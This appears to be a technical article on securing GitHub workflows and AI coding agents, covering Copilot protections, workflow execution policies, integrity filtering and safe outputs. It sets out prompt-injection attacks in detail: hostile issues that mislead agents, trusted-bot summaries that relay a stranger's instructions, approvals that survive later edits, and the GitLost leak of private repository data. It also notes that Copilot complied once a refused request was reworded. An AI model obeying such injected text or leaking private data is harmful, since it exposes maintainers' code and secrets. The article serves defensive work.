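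Khan writes that the fixes removed the risk from the attack he published, in which an outsider could alter an issue, mislead Copilot and run a workflow without approval. He had also sent GitHub a second report about similar behaviour, which he could not yet disclose. That flaw was still present when he tested it on 2 December 2025.

GitHub fixed the timing and the trigger but did not try to make Copilot refuse requests for malicious workflows. Khan says GitHub doesn't regard prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, and he found that Copilot will still commit a malicious workflow if asked. The main protection is therefore the person who approves the run.

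Khan points out that GitHub gave Copilot's workflows normal privileges and relied on approval alone, without the limits it puts on many of Dependabot's runs. He expects some developers to tire of approving Copilot's runs and write software to do it for them, which would leave the original request as the only thing a person checks.

Khan also objects that GitHub gave its own agent a protection that other companies' agents could not use. GitHub has since narrowed this difference with its approval step for pull requests that workflows open using GITHUB_TOKEN.

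### Automations

Users can also create automations, which start Copilot's cloud agent on a schedule or when a chosen event occurs. By default, automations ignore events from users without write access. The automation's creator chooses which tools the agent may use, so an automation that labels issues need not be able to change code.

GitHub attributes an automation's code and pull requests to the person who created the automation. That person can't approve them, just as if they had requested the change by hand. The two-person rule therefore still applies when nobody is present, but an automation may act under a maintainer's name for months after the maintainer last thought about it.

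GitHub warns that an issue or pull request from one automation could start another. For example, if a maintainer lets an automation respond to strangers' issues and it opens a pull request, GitHub attributes that pull request to the maintainer, so a second automation that ignores strangers may respond to it. The stranger's text could then reach an agent meant to respond only to people with write access, much as it did through the triage bot's summary. Any workflows on the resulting pull request would still wait for a person's approval.

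### Settings that weaken the defaults

A project can relax several of these protections:

| Default | What a project can change | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows on Copilot's changes wait for approval | Let them run automatically | The check that stops a hijacked agent from running its own workflow |
| Automations ignore events from users without write access | Accept those events | The gate that keeps strangers from starting the agent |
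| A firewall restricts the agent's internet access | Add exceptions or turn it off | A barrier to sending code or secrets elsewhere |
| GitHub scans the agent's code for security problems | Turn off one or more of the scans | A chance to catch known flaws before review |

Letting workflows run automatically is probably the most tempting change, because Copilot's pull requests otherwise go untested until someone approves the run. It is also the riskiest change for a project whose workflows can access publishing credentials. Accepting events from strangers is easier to justify for an automation that can only apply labels.

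### Separating the right to write code from the right to run it

Copilot's restrictions don't apply to agents that a project runs in its own workflows. Administrators can limit those agents with workflow execution protections, which are policies that GitHub checks before any run begins. GitHub opened a public preview on 18 June 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* that GitHub made the feature generally available on 17 September.

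An administrator lists what is allowed using two types of rule. An actor rule specifies who may start workflows, and can name individual users, repository roles, GitHub Apps, Copilot or Dependabot. An event rule specifies which events may start them, such as a push or a manual start. If either the actor or the event isn't on the list, the workflow doesn't run.

GitHub introduced these rules because write access normally includes the ability to run workflows. For many events, GitHub uses the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run, so someone who can push a commit can rewrite the file and have GitHub run it, possibly with the project's secrets. A check in the same file doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can delete it. An actor rule is in the project's settings, which a push can't change, so a project can let someone contribute code without letting them decide what its automation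 runs.

An organisation can apply one policy to many repositories, which protects it when a developer makes a mistake in a single workflow. But an actor rule doesn't prevent blocked code from running later. If a maintainer merges a contributor's altered workflow, the maintainer is the actor for the next run and the rule allows it, so someone still has to review changes to workflow files.

In evaluate mode, GitHub records what a rule would have blocked but lets the workflow run. An administrator can use this to find, for example, that a nightly release depends on a service account missing from the list. According to Smith, GitHub documents evaluate mode as available only on Enterprise Cloud, its plan for large organisations. Small open-source projects may therefore have to enforce rules without testing them first.

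GitHub is giving projects a trial of its default block on `pull_request_target` before enforcing it permanently. The block began in evaluate mode, and GitHub scheduled two-hour periods of temporary enforcement on 9 and 16 November. During those periods, blocked workflows fail with an error message, which should alert maintainers who have ignored the warnings. A project that needs the event can allow it for particular workflow files and keep the block for the rest.

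### A policy for a repository with two agents

Consider a public repository with a triage agent that labels new issues and a code-writing agent that fixes bugs. Strangers need to be able to start the triage agent, but only maintainers should start the one that writes code. This policy would keep them apart:

| Workflow | Allowed events | Who may start it |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | New issues | Anyone |
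| Code-writing agent | `workflow_dispatch` | Maintain and admin roles |
| Tests | `pull_request` | Anyone |
| All other workflows, including releases | `push` and `workflow_dispatch` | Maintain and admin roles |

The project could not have written this policy during the preview, because each rule then applied to the whole repository. A rule strict enough for the code-writing agent would also have stopped strangers from starting the triage agent. Smith reports that administrators can now apply rules to particular workflow files. GitHub's published examples of event rules don't include new issues, so the project would need to confirm that a rule can list that event.

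If a stranger opens a hostile issue, the triage agent starts and may be misled into posting a bad summary as a comment. The policy doesn't allow comments to start the code-writing agent, so a maintainer has to start it by hand and give it the issue number. This breaks the chain in which a triage bot passed a stranger's instruction to a coding agent, at least until a maintainer asks the coding agent to fix the same issue.

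The last row covers workflows that don't exist yet. Without it, a contributor with write access could add a workflow under a new name and start it with a push. GitHub's new insights show how each rule applied to past runs, so administrators can check that the broad rule and the file-specific rules combine as intended.

The row for tests is a weak point. A contributor with write access could alter the test workflow on a branch in the project's own repository and open a pull request. The policy identifies the workflow by its file path, so the altered version would be allowed to run, and the limits on forks would not apply. The project could allow only maintainers to start tests, but outside contributions would then go untested. Alternatively, the release workflow could get its credentials through OIDC, from a provider that accepts only the main branch's version of that workflow. There would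 then be no stored publishing credential for an altered test workflow to steal.

This policy doesn't need an entry for Dependabot, because anyone may start the tests. If a project adds Dependabot to an actor rule anyway, the rule will probably have the weakness Vincent found in tests of `github.actor`. The default block on `pull_request_target` removes the most dangerous version of Vincent's attack, so a project should be especially careful about making exceptions for both that event and Dependabot.

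### Runs that GitHub holds for approval

On 28 July 2026, GitHub added a protection that requires no policy. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) explains that GitHub now pauses workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious, before they execute. Someone with write access must review and approve each run while signed in to GitHub's website. The protection covers public repositories on GitHub.com.

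GitHub connected the change to attacks that used stolen credentials to push malicious workflow files. Requiring approval on the website should help, because an attacker who has only a personal access token can push a file but can't use the token to sign in and approve the run. An attacker who has taken over a maintainer's browser session might be able to do both. TechRepublic doesn't report any requirement that the approver be a different person from the one who pushed the file.

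It's hard to judge how many attacks this will stop. GitHub has not disclosed what makes a run suspicious or how often it expects to hold a legitimate one. This secrecy makes the detection harder to evade but leaves maintainers with little idea of what to look for. Holding a run has little benefit if the maintainer approves it only to clear the queue. TechRepublic recommends checking who started the run, what changed in the workflow files, which permissions the workflow requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code.

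### What an allowed account can still do

Actor rules would have kept out many of the accounts in earlier cases. A stranger's newly registered App isn't on a project's list, whatever its name ends in. But the rules can't detect when someone else is using an allowed account, so a thief with a stolen token gets through. That would have included a thief with aqua-bot's token, if Aqua had listed that account. A shorter list leaves fewer useful accounts to steal. A project that lists only two maintainers for its release workflow has two accounts to protect instead of perhaps 30.

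A rule about who may start an agent also doesn't limit what the agent reads, so when a maintainer starts the code-writing agent, a stranger's hostile issue still reaches it.

GitHub has added other protections that check the code a workflow uses, regardless of who started it. Since June 2026, the standard action for downloading a repository's code has blocked common ways of fetching a stranger's unreviewed code into a privileged workflow. Developers can override the block, and TechRepublic notes that it doesn't cover every way of fetching the code.

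In October, GitHub (2026) made workflow lockfiles generally available. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions depend on. If an attacker moves a tag, as happened with trivy-action, a workflow with a lockfile keeps running the recorded commit. Administrators can require lockfiles across an organisation. When Dependabot proposes a new version of an action, it updates the lockfile in the same pull request, so whoever merges that pull request also decides which code the workflow will run.

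## GitHub Agentic Workflows: filtering what an agent reads by its author

Copilot's cloud agent never receives comments from people without write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows gives projects a configurable version of that protection for agents they run in their own automation. The project sets the minimum trust level for items the agent can read, and GitHub's software removes everything below it. It works with several companies' agents, including Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini.

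### From plain language to a workflow

A developer describes the agent's task in prose in a Markdown file. Settings at the top of the file list the events that start the workflow, the agent's tools and its permissions. According to GitHub, a compiler turns this file into a normal GitHub Actions workflow. Changing the settings requires recompiling the file, but GitHub loads the prose on each run. An account that can push to the main branch can therefore change the agent's task just by editing the prose.

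Agentic workflows, like other workflows, need restrictions on when they run. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, explains how to add conditions based on author association and limit how often a workflow runs.

### Safe outputs

GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment on the machine. Other containers hold the language model key and the GitHub credentials, and the agent sends its requests through those containers. This defends against attacks like RyotaK's, in which a hijacked agent read the job's credentials and published them. A firewall also limits which internet addresses the agent can reach.

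By default, the agent has read-only permissions, so it cannot post a comment or open a pull request directly. It submits a request, and the system holds the request until the agent has finished. Ordinary code then checks three things:

- **The type of change.** The developer lists which changes the agent may request, such as adding a label or opening a pull request. The system rejects any other kind.
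- **The number of changes.** A developer might allow at most three pull requests per run.
- **The content.** The system removes secrets and unapproved web addresses.

A separate job with write permission then makes the remaining changes. GitHub calls these permitted changes safe outputs. A project can add an AI-based scan for prompt injection before this job, or require a person's approval.

If a hostile issue leads a labelling agent to request a pull request, the system refuses because the developer never listed pull requests as an allowed output. A misleading comment is harder to stop if the agent's job includes posting comments. Developers can also give the agent direct write access or add custom jobs, and GitHub warns that the safe-output checks do not cover all of those changes.

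### Integrity levels

While safe outputs limit what an agent can change, integrity filtering limits what it can read. An integrity level ranks how much a piece of content is trusted, based on its author and who has approved it. A gateway between the agent and GitHub checks the level of each item the agent requests. It removes items below the workflow's threshold before the agent sees them and logs each removal.

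GitHub defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Items by authors labelled OWNER, MEMBER or COLLABORATOR; pull requests from a branch in a public project's own repository; everything in a private repository; items by trusted bots and users |
| unapproved | Items by authors labelled CONTRIBUTOR or FIRST_TIME_CONTRIBUTOR |
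| none | Everything else, including items by authors labelled FIRST_TIMER or NONE |
| blocked | Items by users the project has blocked |

A developer can choose any of the first four as the threshold. With a threshold of approved, for example, the agent sees approved and merged items.

Like author association, the approved level does not establish that an author has write access. Comments from triage collaborators rank as approved, as do those from organisation members who can only read the code. This filter would have let through the comment in CodeAnt's example, where a triage collaborator slipped a value into a maintainer's task.

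The unapproved level is easy to reach, so it blocks casual spam better than it blocks an attacker willing to make a small, helpful contribution first.

If the developer sets no threshold, GitHub applies `approved` in public repositories and no filter in private and internal ones. Setting the threshold to `approved` in a private repository would change little, because everything there already has that level unless the project has refused or blocked it. Trusting content this way is reasonable if only employees write in the repository, but riskier if a bot copies customers' support requests into it.

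GitHub recommends a threshold of `approved` or `merged` for agents that change code. Its advice for triage agents is less consistent. The guide for maintainers says that its recommended triage workflow, Repo Assist, sees all incoming content, including from untrusted users. But it sets the threshold to `unapproved`, which, according to its table, excludes people with no prior relationship to the project. A project that copies this setting may miss bug reports from newcomers. The FAQ instead recommends `none` for triage workflows that need everyone's content.

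### How a project changes an item's level

A project can raise or lower the level of particular items. It can list trusted users, whose content always ranks as approved or higher, and blocked users, whose content the agent never sees. It can also choose approval labels, which raise an issue or pull request to approved, and refusal labels, which lower it to none.

Emoji reactions can also raise or lower an item's level if the project turns that feature on. By default, a thumbs-up or heart raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or confused face lowers it to none. A reaction counts only if the person who added it ranks at approved or above.

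These rules can conflict. The reference and GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post by GitHub's research group, together give this order of precedence:

1. If the project has blocked the author, the agent never sees the item.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is none. A disapproving reaction from a qualified person limits the item to a level the project chooses, normally none.
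3. If the author is a trusted user or bot, or the item has an approval label or a qualified endorsing reaction, its level rises to at least approved.
4. Otherwise, the item keeps the level that its author and merge status gave it.

Neither account covers an item that has both a refusal label and an endorsing reaction. GitHub says refusal always overrides promotion, which suggests that the label takes precedence, but its example involves two labels rather than a label and a reaction.

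A refusal label such as "needs-security-review" is weaker than a block. It gives an issue the level none, so an agent with a threshold of none still reads the issue.

An organisation can keep central lists of users and labels, which GitHub combines with each workflow's own lists. If the security team discovers a stolen account, it can block that account in every agentic workflow at once. Central lists can also grant too much trust, because a user added to the central trusted list is trusted even in workflows whose developers never considered that user.

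GitHub applies the threshold and the permitted repositories, but not the lists of blocked users, trusted users or labels, to some of the commands that prepare data before the agent starts. A blocked maintainer's comment could therefore pass this first filter. If the preparation step saved the comment in a file for the agent, the agent could read it despite the block.

### The read and write rules

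Integrity filtering is built on decentralized information flow control (DIFC), an established method of tracking where data comes from and where it may go. Every agent and every resource, such as an issue or a file, has two labels, each of which is a set of tags. These labels are separate from GitHub's issue labels.

The secrecy label, S, records the restricted sources of the data. The integrity label, I, records how trustworthy the data is. For an agent a and a resource r, GitHub Next's rules are:

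| Action | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the resource | S(r) ⊆ S(a) | I(r) ⊇ I(a) |
| The agent writes to the resource | S(r) ⊇ S(a) | I(r) ⊆ I(a) |

The symbol ⊆ means every tag in the first set is also in the second, and ⊇ means the reverse. In words, an agent may read only data that it is cleared for and that is trustworthy enough. It may write only to places that are at least as restricted as what it may have read and no more trusted than the agent itself.

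As a simplified example, suppose a threshold of approved corresponds to the set of tags {unapproved, approved}. The agent can read a maintainer's comment, which has both tags, and a merged commit, which has both plus a third. The gateway removes a stranger's issue because it has neither tag.

An agent that may read a private repository has that repository's secrecy tag. A public issue has an empty secrecy label, which lacks that tag, so the write rule forbids the agent from posting on the issue. The rule applies whatever the post contains, so it doesn't depend on recognising private text.

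GitHub divides the work between two programs. The guard, which contains the GitHub-specific logic, assigns the tags. The reference monitor compares the sets of tags without using their meanings, so GitHub can support another source, such as Jira, by writing a new guard. The comparison is simple enough to get right, so most of the risk lies in assigning the tags, which the guard bases partly on GitHub identities.

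### Five items at the default threshold

Suppose a public repository uses the default threshold, `approved`. The project has chosen "agent-approved" as an approval label and "needs-security-review" as a refusal label, and has blocked nobody.

| Item | Starting level | What changes it | Final level | Does the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue | none | Nothing | none | No |
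| The same issue with "agent-approved" | none | The approval label raises it | approved | Yes |
| The same issue with both labels | none | The refusal label overrides the approval label | none | No |
| A comment by Dependabot | approved | Nothing | approved | Yes |
| A comment from a maintainer's stolen account | approved | Nothing | approved | Yes |

With a threshold of merged, the agent would read none of these items. With a threshold of none, it would read all five.

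The filter handles the first three rows as a maintainer would want, provided a trustworthy person applied the approval label. It also avoids the mistake behind the attacks that used Dependabot as cover, because it checks who wrote an item rather than who triggered the latest event.

### When a trusted bot repeats a stranger's words

GitHub maintains a built-in list of trusted bots that includes Dependabot and Copilot. The guide for maintainers also lists github-actions among the recognised bots, which rank as approved. GitHub Next describes a `trusted-bots` setting that lets a project add others by name, so a project should check that each name still belongs to the App it expects.

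If a triage workflow posts a summary of a stranger's issue as github-actions[bot], GitHub's rules rank the summary as approved. The published calculation uses the author, the merge status, the repository's visibility, and any labels or reactions, but not what the bot read before writing the summary.

A coding agent with the default threshold would therefore see the summary but not the issue it came from. If the summary repeated a hostile instruction, the agent could not compare it with the original, and the instruction would appear to come from a trusted source. This scenario is inferred from GitHub's rules, not taken from a published attack.

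A triage agent that reads strangers' issues has a low integrity label, so under the write rule for integrity, its summary should have a low label too. The least-trusted-input rule requires the same. But the summary is posted as a GitHub comment, and when the next agent requests that comment, the guard assigns it a new level based on the bot's name, so the information that the text came from a stranger is lost.

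Pull requests have the same problem. If a hijacked agent asks to open a pull request and the request passes the safe-output checks, the system may put the change on a branch in the project's own repository. Pull requests from such branches rank as approved on a public repository, so another agent may read the hijacked agent's description as trusted text.

GitHub recommends connecting agents in this way, and presents Repo Assist as a gate that code-changing agents depend on before they run. The safe-output checks would remove secrets and unapproved links from Repo Assist's comments, but would let through a plain English instruction that contains neither. The optional scan for prompt injection might catch the instruction, but it relies on a model and could miss it.

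A project can add the triage bot to the coding agent's list of blocked users, since a block overrides the built-in trust. But blocking github-actions[bot] would also hide useful comments posted by every other workflow. The project could instead run the triage bot under a separate GitHub App and block only that App, but GitHub's loop rule would no longer apply to the bot's comments. The coding agent also needs another way to receive its task, such as an issue that a maintainer has reviewed.

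### Who can apply an approval label

GitHub describes approval labels as a way for a trusted reviewer to mark content as safe, but the published rule checks only whether the item has the label. GitHub sets a minimum level for anyone who endorses an item with a reaction. It describes no equivalent check for anyone who applies a label.

A triage collaborator can apply labels and could therefore approve a stranger's issue for an agent that changes code. But the collaborator's own comments already rank as approved, so they could get the same result without the label by copying the stranger's text into a comment.

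Bots that apply labels are a greater concern. GitHub Next's sample configuration uses "triaged" as an approval label, but a triage bot might naturally apply that label to every issue it has processed. The bot could then approve every stranger's issue without any person reading it. If it labeled only some issues, a stranger could still try to get it to label theirs.

A project should therefore reserve its approval labels for people and leave them off the list of labels its agents may apply. Endorsing reactions give better control because the system checks who added them, but by default that check accepts every collaborator and organisation member, including those without write access.

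An approval may also remain in effect after the approved text changes. A stranger can write a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to approve it, and then edit the description. The approval label remains, and GitHub's published calculation has no step that lowers the level after an edit. Locking the issue when the workflow starts would not prevent this, because the description could already have been edited by then.

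Merged pull requests have a similar problem, because their authors, who may be outsiders, can still edit the descriptions after the merge, even though the merged commits can't change. A developer who chooses the merged threshold so that the agent reads only reviewed code should therefore check whether it also reads descriptions.

### A stolen maintainer account

GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter depends on maintainers being trustworthy. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and posts malicious comments, the system still ranks those comments as approved. The same would apply to a service account with a role on the repository, such as Trivy's aqua-bot.

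GitHub Next responds that the firewall, the agent's isolated environment and safe outputs would severely limit the damage. This is convincing for an agent that can only add labels, but if the agent can open pull requests, the attacker could still get it to propose a harmful change, and a reviewer would have to notice it.

The filter's failure may matter little if the stolen account has write access, because the thief can already change code and rewrite the agent's instructions. It matters more if the account has only the triage role or belongs to a member with read access, because the thief can't push code but can post comments that reach an agent able to propose changes.

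A thief could also edit a maintainer's existing text, as RyotaK's attack did with trusted users' issues, and the edited text would keep its approved level.

Once a project discovers the theft, it can block the account and hide all of its content from the agent.

### GitLost and the missing secrecy control

The integrity rules protect an agent from untrustworthy text, while the secrecy rules are meant to keep private text from leaking. According to GitHub Next, the system tracks secrecy but does not yet enforce it, so integrity filtering cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

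Noma Security, a company that sells security tools for AI agents, demonstrated such a leak in July 2026. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes an agentic workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue, read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones, and post a comment. The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting, but it also asked for the contents of files.
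2. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
3. The agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from a public repository and a private one.
4. The agent posted both in a comment that anyone could read.

The model's own safeguards did not prevent the leak. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the researchers' instruction on its own, but complied after they added one connecting word that made the request look like part of the task Copilot was already doing.

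Noma demonstrated GitLost on its own repositories, so it exposed no other organisation's data. Its claim that an attacker needs no credentials is correct, but the project must have given the workflow a personal access token, which, according to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow needs to read other repositories. GitLost is therefore a realistic risk only for projects that have given an agent this extra access.

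Noma's demonstration is also a limited test of integrity filtering. At the default threshold, the gateway should remove an issue by someone with no role on the project. Because Noma owned the repositories, its issue may have come from an account that the filter would trust. An outsider's attack could still succeed if the workflow's threshold were set to `none` or if someone had applied an approval label to the issue.

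The system's controls would have affected the attack in different ways:

| Control | Effect on the GitLost attack |
|---|---|
| Threshold of approved | Removes the issue if its author has no role and nobody has approved it |
| Limiting the agent to the public repository | Prevents the agent from reading the private file |
| Safe-output checks | Little effect, because the workflow allowed comments and an ordinary README contains no credentials |
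| Firewall | No effect, because the text left through GitHub itself |
| Enforced secrecy rule | Blocks the public comment, whoever wrote the issue |

Developers can apply the second control today with the `allowed-repos` setting. Without it, the agent may read every repository its token can access. In DevOps.com's *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between the agent's permissions, which covered private repositories, and its input, which came from a public one. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) lists Noma's recommendations, which include giving agents only the access they need and limiting what they can disclose publicly.

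Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing and proposed a note in the documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the note and had not responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site.

The secrecy rule for writing would have prevented this leak. Because the agent had access to the private repository, the rule would have blocked it from posting on the public issue, even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue. The Next Web also reported that the flaw has no fix in code, which is true of prompt injection in general but too pessimistic about this leak.

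Enforcing that rule would stop an agent with access to a private repository from posting even a harmless answer on a public issue. A project that uses private information to help outside users would need an exception, such as allowing answers that a person has checked before release. Many projects could avoid the problem by running two agents, one that reads private repositories and reports only to private places, and another that reads and answers public issues.
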